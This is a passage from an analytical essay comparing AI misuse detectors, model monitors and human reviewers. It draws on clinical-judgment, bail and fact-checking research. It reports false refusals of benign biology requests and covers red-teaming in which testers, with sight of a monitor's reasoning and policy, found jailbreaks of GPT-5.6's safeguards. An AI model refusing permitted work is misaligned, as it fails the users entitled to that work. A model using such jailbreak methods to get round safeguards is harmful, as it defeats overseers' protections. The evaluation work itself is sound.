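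SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested Astra for both missed misuse and false refusals by giving the model and its safeguards a mixture of harmful and benign biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, compared with 66.2% for the largest GPT-5.6 model, but it also refused 4.7% of the benign ones, compared with 1%. Some of the improvement may have come from greater caution. The test also counted evasive answers as refusals and did not separate the model's own refusals from the monitor's.

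The main attraction of a model monitor is that a company can change the policy without training a new detector. OpenAI's *Technical report: Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes one that anyone can download in two sizes. OpenAI measured both with the F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high. On an older public set of OpenAI moderation examples, both sizes scored 82.9%. On ToxicChat, another public set, the larger scored 79.3% and the smaller 79.9%, so greater size made no useful difference. GPT-5, a far larger general model, scored 79.8% and 81.0% on the two sets, respectively.

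OpenAI observed that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slower and more expensive to run. Training a classifier therefore makes sense for a familiar kind of abuse with many past cases. A model monitor such as gpt-oss-safeguard is more useful when the policy is new or changes often.

### How well detectors stand up to attack

Error rates on a fixed test are weak evidence of how well a detector will handle an attacker who keeps trying. OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and its safeguards. The best attack at first succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and OpenAI's changes reduced this to zero. But in every round of testing, testers from the UK's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across many hacking tasks, often within hours. The testers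 could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, which real attackers cannot. OpenAI worked to fix the specific attacks they reported, but the institute expected to find similar ones.

Astra seems to have held up better. One measured part of OpenAI's automated testing used an estimated 200,000 processor hours. That part and other searches found further jailbreaks, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four private testing firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for being serious.

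Automated systems are catching up with people at finding these weaknesses. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method, probably largely automated, that would find at least as many jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounties combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September.

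### Patterns across many conversations

All of these detectors can miss a user who splits a forbidden request into permissible steps. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine such steps across sessions, accounts and products into something harmful. Detecting this requires a view of the whole account, which Anthropic's hierarchical summaries provide.

A company can also use such summaries to classify attack techniques and score each account's risk. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) summarised the activity of each of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking, and matched 13,873 actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, how much Claude contributed and the actual or possible impact.

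The score adds these parts, whereas traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply them. Multiplication gives zero whenever one part is zero, so a user with clear intent and working malware but no known victim would score zero. Adding keeps such a case near the top of the queue. Guru and colleagues accept that the score measures concern and does not forecast whether an attack will succeed.

The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (.27), and an estimate of the user's technical skill correlated about as weakly with the rest of the score (.28). The only group to reach the maximum score, a cyber-espionage operation, used 30 techniques, fewer than several of the low-risk accounts. It stood out because it had set up Claude to carry out successive stages of an attack with little human direction. A detector that scored each request separately could easily miss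 that pattern. However, Anthropic had already banned every account in the study, so the study cannot show how many innocent security researchers would score just as high.

### How far Meehl's findings carry over

A classifier with a fixed threshold is a mechanical rule, and a linear probe is almost exactly the kind of formula that outperformed the clinicians. Anthropic trained its probe on scores from a larger classifier, so the probe resembles Goldberg's models of his psychologists and should be as consistent as those models.

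But Meehl proposed using formulas only to combine facts. A detector also has to find the facts, in text that its target may have written to mislead it. Most of the formulas that outperformed human judges had been fitted to real outcomes, while Anthropic trained its classifiers on synthetic examples and a written constitution. The classifiers can become very good at applying the policy without anyone knowing whether the people they stop are dangerous.

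A model monitor is closer to a clinician than to a formula. It assesses the whole conversation, so it can take account of combinations that nobody listed beforehand, such as the poisons helpline and the lethal dose. It also has some of the clinician's inconsistency, since a small change in the wording of the policy or the conversation can change the verdict. This is easier to fix in a machine, because a company can run the monitor 29 times on the cases that matter most and average the results, whereas Goldberg needed 29 psychologists.

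Averaging does not correct mistakes that every run shares. Anthropic's second-stage classifier comes from the same family of models as the Claude model it guards, so a disguised request that gets past one may well get past the other. OpenAI trains its models to refuse biological requests and trains its classifiers separately, to try to make the two less likely to fail together.

A company can also run a monitor on every conversation and test it on thousands of cases with known answers, which it could never do with a human reviewer. Measuring recall on live traffic is much harder. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes Anthropic's tools for translating a model's internal activity into text, which underlie monitors the company already runs in production. As of December 2026, the interpretability team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of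 defence. The team's monitoring work mainly targets bad behaviour by the model itself, which may not appear in its written reasoning. Misuse is easier to observe in one respect, because a user has to put the request into words.

Meehl's case rested on studies in which the rule and the professional judged the same people. The published tests of these detectors don't compare them with human reviewers in this way. Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors with one another, and OpenAI had experts in biology and cybersecurity validate its test cases, so human judgment set the correct answers. A recall of 94.8% might be far better than a tired reviewer's or somewhat worse than a good one's. The evidence for replacing reviewers is therefore weaker than the evidence for letting detectors do the initial screening.

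Some cases also depend on facts that aren't in the conversation. OpenAI lets vetted security teams use its models under looser safeguards. On tasks that involve writing a working demonstration of a software flaw, Astra completed 2.4% under the ordinary safeguards and 92% under the looser ones. The requests were the same, but the right response depended on who was asking. A detector couldn't have determined that from the conversation, though it could apply the answer consistently once somebody had checked.

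## The case for experienced analysts

Some professionals judge well without being able to explain how. The psychologist Gary Klein has spent much of his career studying such people at work, especially firefighters and nurses. His field, naturalistic decision making, examines how experienced people decide in real settings, often in a hurry and with incomplete information. Its findings suggest a reason to keep experienced analysts, who may notice danger from signs that nobody has put into a policy or a set of training examples. A company that replaced an analyst with a rule would lose this ability without realizing it.

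### How fire commanders decide

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 fire officers who averaged 23 years' experience. The researchers expected to hear about difficult choices. But the first chief told Klein, "I don't make decisions," according to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*.

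The officers described 32 challenging incidents, and the researchers identified 156 moments when an officer could have acted differently. In 127 of them, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do. The officers compared options in only 18 cases, and in the other 11 they had to invent a response. Most of the decisions took less than a minute.

Klein and his colleagues called this process recognition-primed decision making. It works roughly like this:

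1. The commander recognises the fire as a familiar type from signs such as the smoke, the building and the way the fire is moving.
2. This brings to mind what should happen next and what crews usually do about it, starting with the most typical action.
3. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out that action in this particular place.
4. If it seems to work, the commander gives the order. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it or turns to the next most typical action.
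5. If events don't go as expected, the commander sizes up the situation again.

One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down from the supports of a sign. He first thought of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front, and he saw that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. A rescue strap had the same drawback. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. Those belts can fasten from behind. He considered these options one at a time, in less than a minute.

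The belt was too big for her, and she slipped out of it and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. His method quickly gave him an option that seemed workable, but it was not the best one. The need for speed makes that reasonable when someone is about to fall, but it is a weaker reason to rely on the intuition of an analyst who has an hour to think about a ban.

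Another officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house became very hot and very quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not fit together as they normally do.

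The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon later defined intuition in much the same way, as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". His research with William Chase in the 1970s had suggested that chess masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces. As Larrick and Feiler explain, masters remember positions from real games better than novices do because they have learned what happens in chess. Their general memory is no better, so they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random.

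Meehl and Dawes could accept much of this, because they were happy for people to collect the facts. The rule "if the roof is about to collapse, get out" is useless to someone who cannot tell when a roof is about to collapse. One officer in the study could tell because the roof felt spongy underfoot.

The study makes it believable that fire officers have a real skill, but it doesn't measure that skill. The researchers studied how the officers decided and did not score how often they were right. They also relied on the officers' memories of incidents, some of which had happened more than five years earlier.

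### Signs that nurses could not name

Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not describe how. When the researchers asked about particular babies, they found a range of signs, some of them not yet in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and Gamblian created a training programme from these findings after confirming them with nurses from another hospital.

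*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) shows how such interviews work. The study looked at necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease that kills 20 to 40% of the infants who develop it. Each nurse recalled a baby in whom they had correctly suspected the disease. The interviewers drew a timeline of the case and used it to ask what the nurse had thought and suspected at each point. They also asked for a case in which the nurse had wrongly suspected the disease, and one in which the nurse had missed the early signs.

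Textbooks often listed the signs of the disease without separating early ones from late ones. Almost any sign can have an innocent explanation on its own, so experienced nurses looked for combinations. If they saw one or two early digestive signs, such as a swelling belly, they watched the baby more closely. If two or more of these appeared with signs of infection, such as a change in skin colour, they usually alerted a doctor or the nurse in charge. If they saw a late sign, such as a hard abdomen, they told the doctor immediately.

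This is close to a mechanical rule. Discovering the signs took experience, but applying them may take much less. Militello was surprised to find few differences between 14 nurses nominated as experts by their managers and five with only one to three years in intensive care. She suggests that two years of nursing may be enough to learn the strategies. The managers may also not have been very good at picking out the most skilled nurses. Nobody counted how often either group raised false alarms about healthy babies.

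A written list of signs can make experts less accurate. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman asked doctors to diagnose skin complaints from photographs. Trainees were more accurate if they first read a list of the features in the photograph, but family doctors and dermatologists were less accurate with the list than when they examined the photograph in their usual way.

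This is a possible problem for the compromise in which a reviewer answers set questions and a formula combines the answers, because the questions could disrupt a skilled reviewer's reading of the case. But the lists in the experiment included irrelevant features, so a short form limited to important signs might be less disruptive.

### When experience produces skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting errors in judgment, had good reason to distrust intuition. As a young man he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he still felt just as sure. He called this feeling the "illusion of validity".

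Kahneman and Klein spent several years studying why one of them kept finding skill in expert judgment and the other kept finding error. They expected to disagree on many points but mostly agreed. In their view, skilled intuition needs an environment of high validity, where the signs a judge can observe are reliably linked to the outcome. The judge also needs long practice with rapid, clear feedback to learn those signs.

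A burning building probably shows some signs before it collapses, and a fire officer soon finds out whether the building collapses. By contrast, public information can't reliably predict that a share will rise, because traders would already have bought it and pushed up the price. An environment can have high validity and still involve luck. For example, good poker players lose many hands, but they can learn which bets are favourable.

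Practice also has to be difficult enough. Larrick and Feiler say that reaching the highest level usually takes thousands of hours, and that people stop improving if the work no longer challenges them. A doctor who sees only simple cases for 10,000 hours will not become good at hard ones.

People can learn the wrong lesson even from quick, clear feedback. Robin Hogarth, another researcher on judgment, calls environments where this happens "wicked". His example is an early twentieth-century physician who often had a feeling that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he spread the disease himself. His predictions came true, and a record of them would have looked impressive. He would have had to compare these patients with similar ones he had not touched to discover the mistake.

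Experts cannot judge their own skill by how confident they feel. Kahneman and Klein explain that people feel confident when the evidence tells a consistent story, even if that evidence is weak or repetitive. According to Larrick and Feiler, people who are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right only about 70% of the time. Some experts do much better. *How generalizable is good judgment?* mentions meteorologists, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers, who are all well calibrated in their own fields. All three groups get regular, clear feedback, and when they call something 70% likely, it happens about 70% of the time.

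In an interview with McKinsey, even Klein said that people should evaluate a gut feeling deliberately before acting on it, though he called it an important data point. Kahneman accepted that people under time pressure have to follow their intuition, but he trusted it less than Klein did on unusual problems.

### When an algorithm does better

Kahneman and Klein think algorithms clearly outperform people at two extremes. When validity is very low, the signs are so weak that people have trouble detecting them or using them consistently. An algorithm will also often be wrong, but less often than people. When validity is very high, a person who pays attention will nearly always be right, but algorithms do better because people's attention sometimes lapses. Their example is the automatic transport systems at airports.

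Kahneman and Klein believe that Meehl's successors mostly studied tasks where the available signs predict outcomes only weakly. They know of no case where clinicians missed a highly valid sign that an algorithm detected and used, which they attribute to people being good at learning strong signs from experience. Libby's bankers may be a partial exception from another field, since most of them did worse than a single financial ratio they had all been shown.

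A rare outcome can still have reliable signs, though people will need to see more cases to learn them. Necrotizing enterocolitis affects fewer than 8% of infants in intensive care, but nurses seem to learn its signs. Kahneman and Klein also recommend algorithms for approving personal loans, and say that predicting defaults is a low-validity task because defaults are rare, but rarity alone doesn't seem enough to show that.

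Between the extremes, the signs are useful but imperfect, and skilled people have a better chance of matching an algorithm. There may also be no suitable algorithm. Kahneman and Klein list five conditions for building and using one:

- confidence that the list of variables is adequate
- a reliable, measurable outcome to predict
- a body of similar cases
- benefits that justify the cost
- a low chance that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete

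Even when all five hold, they want people to keep monitoring the algorithm's performance and watching for changes in the environment.

These conditions favor experts less than they first seem to. Dawes's equal-weight formula works with far fewer past cases than a fitted formula needs. An expert who never learns the outcome cannot become skilled at predicting it, so the lack of a measurable outcome is as bad for the expert as for the algorithm. The case for experts is strongest when nobody has yet worked out which variables to include, as with the nurses before Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed them.

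Kahneman and Klein still disagree about checklists, which are halfway between judgment and a rule. Klein likes them for repetitive tasks, such as a pilot's preparations for take-off, but thinks they are less useful in confusing situations, because it takes expertise to know whether a condition on the list has been met. Kahneman thinks people need checklists most in low-validity situations, because a checklist may stop them from becoming overconfident. Both could be right about reviewers, since a checklist can remind a reviewer to ask whether a threat is credible, but the reviewer still has to judge whether it is.

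### Good at one task and poor at the next

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers who admired experts and researchers who distrusted them were both right, but that neither had the whole explanation. Whether experts become competent depends partly on the task. Kahneman and Klein give his lists of professions:

| Performance of experienced professionals | Professions |
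|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

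Shanteau found that the good performers tended to have predictable outcomes, plenty of experience, good feedback and material that stayed the same while they examined it. Most of the poor performers had to judge what other people would do. Formulas also beat experts from several of these poorly performing professions in the studies that Meehl and his successors reviewed. Intelligence analysts, whose work is the closest to that of an AI company's investigators, were among the poor performers, which is a bad sign for the company.

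But skill can vary within a profession. Kahneman and Klein think most experts have "fractionated expertise", meaning they are skilled in some parts of their job and not in others. Auditors, for example, may be good with "hard" data such as the money customers owe, and much weaker on "soft" data such as signs of fraud. That example is relevant to misuse monitoring, but the evidence for it is thin, since it comes from a personal communication from Shanteau. Weather forecasters are a better-documented example, as they are more successful at routine predictions of temperature and rain than at predicting hail.

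Johnston, writing about intelligence work in *Reducing Analytic Error*, says that experts are better than novices at recognising patterns and solving problems, but that their forecasts are unreliable. An analyst could therefore be good at recognising a familiar group behind a new account but bad at predicting whether a particular user will become violent.

Experts often can't tell where their skill ends. Kahneman emphasises that people who get good feedback on one task become confident and carry that confidence over to another. A financial analyst who knows a company well may be able to predict its sales but not tell whether its shares are underpriced. Klein emphasises that real experts can notice when a case is unlike anything they have seen, as the officer in the burning house did. People can notice an odd case by comparing it with past cases, but to recognise a bad intuition they need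 to know where it came from, and they usually don't.

### How often experts are right

Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking people who work with them. This can work for fire captains, because colleagues can see how far a fire spread under each captain. But Larrick and Feiler point out that an astrologer can reason consistently and eloquently and still be wrong about everything. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain General Models of Expertise*, say expertise should mean measured performance on the field's tasks.

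Colleagues may disagree about which analysts are good. In *Better Together*, 15 people used the official American standards to rate the reasoning in 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual ratings were unreliable despite training, and the paper recommends using at least three raters for each report. An AI company that identifies its best analysts from one manager's opinion could easily pick the wrong people.

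A respected expert can also spread a method that nobody has tested. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) criticises the spread of a technique by Richards Heuer, an influential American intelligence officer, in which analysts compare each piece of evidence with several possible explanations. When others suggested testing the technique, Heuer said he would be inclined to stick with his common sense unless the test copied exactly how agencies used it. In a later experiment, analysts trained in the technique made one kind of logical error in their probability judgments more often than untrained colleagues.

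Experts can outperform novices and still do no better than a simple formula. Weather forecasting is a good test, because it has the regular feedback that Kahneman and Klein ask for. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (Stewart, Roebber and Bosart, 1997) found that forecasters predicted temperature and rain very accurately. They did better than the forecasting model then in use, but only about as well as a linear regression, a fitted formula of the kind Dawes studied. Accuracy also varied much more between tasks than between forecasters.

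Newer evidence on intelligence analysts is more favourable than Shanteau's list. When Kahneman and Klein wrote, the main evidence on political forecasting was a long study by Philip Tetlock, in which experts predicted long-term events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit's reports. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right about 60% of the time. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling which events would happen, and analysts overall were underconfident.

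These analysts' forecasts covered about a year at most, and one was that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months, so easier predictions could explain their accuracy. However, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) found similar accuracy in a further set of forecasts, and no evidence that easy topics explained it. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) also found lasting differences in skill among 743 people who made over 150,000 forecasts in two years. If short-term political events were as unpredictable as share prices, the same people would not have kept doing well.

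The Canadian analysts' success doesn't refute Meehl, because Mandel and Barnes did not test them against a statistical rule that had the same information. The analysts were underconfident, so Mandel and Barnes later used a simple formula to move each probability closer to 0 or 100%, for example from 75% to 90%. This reduced the average gap between the stated probabilities and what actually happened from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The improvement may be smaller on new forecasts, because Mandel and Barnes chose the size of the adjustment using the same forecasts they tested it on.

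## The case for analysts reviewing what machines flag

Mandel and Barnes improved analysts' forecasts by applying a formula to them. AI companies reverse that order when they have an analyst check what a detector flags. The usual reason is that machines can check far more activity than people can, but analysts can add context, such as the contract that explains why a security firm wants malware.

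American bail judges often work in a similar way, with an algorithm that recommends whether to release a defendant before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) explains that people hope the judge will add information the algorithm lacks and correct its errors. But it warns that the judge may also bring back the biases and mistakes that led people to adopt the algorithm.

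An analyst working with a detector could do better than the analyst alone and still do worse than the detector alone. If a person has to make the decision, for legal reasons for example, the company only needs to know whether the detector helps that person. If the company is free to choose, pairing them is worthwhile only if they do better together than either does alone.

### Pairs against the better partner

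Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, as in most review queues.

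The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The pair beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One of the experiments used the same set-up for several tasks. People working alone spotted fake hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI alone and 69% for the pair. When the task was identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

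If these findings are right, a reviewer adds most where the reviewer is already better than the detector. AI companies have published no comparison of the two that would show where that is the case. The results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one queue. The benchmark is also hard to beat, because the best performer in each experiment is chosen after the results are known.

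Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the data. By October 2026 they had covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. Human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever partner did better alone by 0.35, so better models have evidently not solved the problem. However, only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone.

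Human-AI pairs did better in the newer studies when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, and the earlier review found just three experiments that had divided the work in advance. Still, it is some reason to give the reviewer a separate job, such as checking who the user is, rather than ask for a second opinion on the same text.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

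Angelova and colleagues studied judges' overrides of an algorithm in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Each judge received a report with two risk scores, a recommendation to release or detain, and details the algorithm did not use, such as a description of the charges. The judges generally decided based on this report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so their working conditions were fairly similar to a content reviewer's. They overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention.

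A lenient judge will release more people who go on to offend than a strict one, even if both are equally good at judging which defendants are risky. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They also had to account for selective labels, the gap in the record that arises when people learn the truth only about cases somebody chose to examine or act on. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Because the courts assigned judges more or less at random, the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes by comparing judges who released different shares of similar defendants.

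In one study, judges' overrides of an algorithm raised the rate of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% would have done better choosing their overrides by coin flip.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Grove and Meehl lacked this kind of evidence in 1996, though it separates good judges from bad ones, not true "broken legs" (unusual facts that justify overriding an algorithm) from false ones. The better judges had about as many years of experience as the rest and overrode the algorithm about as often, so a court could not have identified them by either measure. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Judges in one city are too narrow a basis for a hiring policy, but an AI company should not assume that former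 police officers make the best reviewers.

The judges differed mainly in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and money. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable fall in misconduct. A reviewer could easily react the same way after an attack makes the news.

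However, a court can't assume that its algorithm is better than its judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk tool's recommendation in some cases and not in others. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with the tool about 6 percentage points more often but did not reduce the judge's error rate. The tool alone and a large language model both did worse than the judge. The tool would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have offended than the judge did.

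The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Wisconsin tool was generally harsher than the judge, so its poor result may be partly due to where its designers set the threshold. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness before making comparisons. An AI company could make the same adjustment, since a detector that looks worse than its reviewers may only need a different threshold.

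### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's recommendation even when other available information shows that it is wrong. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a bad recommendation, as when a reviewer bans a novelist because a detector flagged a murder scene. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning. Even an alert reviewer cannot correct the detector's omissions if they see only flagged conversations.

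Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people stop listening to a system after seeing it make mistakes. A review queue in which 99% of the flags are wrong seems especially likely to cause it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises research on both tendencies. Time pressure and complex tasks encourage automation bias, while seeing a system repeat the same mistake encourages aversion. Letting people adjust the system's output makes them more willing to use it.

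De-Arteaga and colleagues also found a rare natural test of whether staff notice a machine's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-abuse hotline decide which calls to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20. Some high-scoring cases also got a label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close those without an investigation. A technical fault then made the tool show some wrong scores.

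The workers took the tool into account but did not always follow it. They investigated 58% of the highest-risk cases before the county introduced it and 71% afterwards. But they investigated only 66% of the cases labelled highest-risk, and 57% of those labelled by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Investigations of the underrated cases were also much more likely to lead to services for the family.

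The "right" score in this study is only what the tool would have calculated without the fault, and most of the errors were small. The workers also had advantages that many reviewers lack. They heard the call, which the tool did not use, and they could look up the family's records, including the facts the tool had got wrong. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired later would do as well. The workers had more trouble spotting inflated scores outside the top range, which is a drawback for misuse monitoring because a reviewer's main task there is to clear false alarms.

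Two randomised trials have since found that risk scores help child-protection staff. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, gave workers an algorithm for some of 4,681 cases. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 29% lower in those cases than in cases workers handled without it. Workers with the algorithm also paid more attention to information that complemented it. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a risk score, they directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Both trials measured real outcomes, so they are more persuasive than most laboratory studies. But they compared assisted staff with unassisted staff, so they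 can't show whether the algorithm would have done better alone.

Staff may use such scores selectively. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much emphasis on past events and particular risk factors. That may have been true, but people can easily say the same about any score they dislike.

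A recommendation can also affect people's decisions without telling them anything new, because it changes how risky each choice is for them. A judge who follows an algorithm's recommendation and turns out to be wrong can blame the algorithm. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases.

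More public scrutiny doesn't necessarily improve reviewers' decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in defendants' misconduct. A reviewer who expects blame for clearing a dangerous user, but none for banning a harmless one, has a similar reason to agree with the flag.

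### Counting the same evidence twice

Even people who take a machine's advice seriously may combine it badly with what they already know. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays. They saw each image alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

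The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions raised their accuracy when the AI's probability was close to 0 or 100% and lowered it when the AI was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve the radiologists' diagnoses. So they could add useful information, but they didn't combine it correctly with the AI's predictions.

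They gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The second mistake can make a person worse off for having received the advice. The researchers show that the first can't do this on its own, though it wastes some of the advice's value.

A reviewer could make the same mistake with a threat. Suppose one user in 101 in a queue is dangerous, so the odds are 1 to 100, and a certain violent phrase is ten times as common among dangerous users as among harmless ones. The odds that a user who writes the phrase is dangerous are then 1 to 10, or about 9%. Now suppose a detector flags the conversation because of that phrase. A reviewer who counts the phrase and the flag as separate evidence will multiply by ten twice and arrive at odds of 1 to 1, or 50%, even though the flag adds no information beyond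 the phrase.

The overlap between what people and the AI know therefore matters as much as skill. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that when they have little information in common, even imperfect people benefit from AI advice. As the AI improves, though, it eventually does better alone. Moehring, one of the radiology researchers, suggested in an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that developers could train AI tools to focus on what people are not already looking at. This might make the tool less accurate on its own but improve the combined accuracy of the person and the tool.

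Agarwal and colleagues found that for most of the X-rays, it was best to let either the radiologist or the AI decide alone. Radiologists still had a role, but showing them the AI's prediction was usually the wrong way to use them.

### Choosing which cases to pass on

Deferral means a detector passes a case to an analyst instead of deciding it. The company can then automate the easy cases and save its analysts for the ones where they are likely to make a difference. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) explores a version for content moderation in which people choose in advance where the model may decide alone. This approach suits a large volume of cases better than asking a person to approve every decision.

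*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested deferral on fact-checking. About 1,500 Americans judged whether statements were true, using a probability estimate from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When the model put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed the model. They also put in less effort when the model seemed sure, spending about 40% less time on a statement rated certainly true than on one rated 50%.

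A second experiment compared different ways of dividing the work:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI advice | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with AI advice | 72.3% |
| AI decides the clear cases, people decide the rest without advice | 74.7% |
| AI decides the clear cases, people decide the rest with advice | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have been correct about 73.3% of the time. Most of the improvement over unaided people therefore came from choosing whether the AI or a person should decide each case, and advice on the remaining cases added almost nothing.

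The advantage of keeping people involved shrank as models improved. In a 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, which got 86.4% of statements right by itself with web access. The best policy would pass 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and the gain over full automation would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people made every decision with Sol's advice, accuracy would drop to 83.0%.

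The participants were members of the public checking facts from Wikipedia, and they had no private records. An analyst who can see an account's history or contact a customer may add more. The experiment also treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they rarely are in misuse monitoring.

It is possible to take unequal costs into account with a simple rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that missing a case of misuse costs 1,000, wrongly banning a user costs 20, and a review costs 1. An analyst who reviews a case misses 20% of misuse and wrongly bans 5% of harmless users. If p is the probability that a case is misuse, the expected costs are:

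- Ignoring the case costs 1000p.
- Banning without review costs 20(1 − p).
- Review costs 1 + 0.2 × 1000p + 0.05 × 20(1 − p), which simplifies to 2 + 199p.

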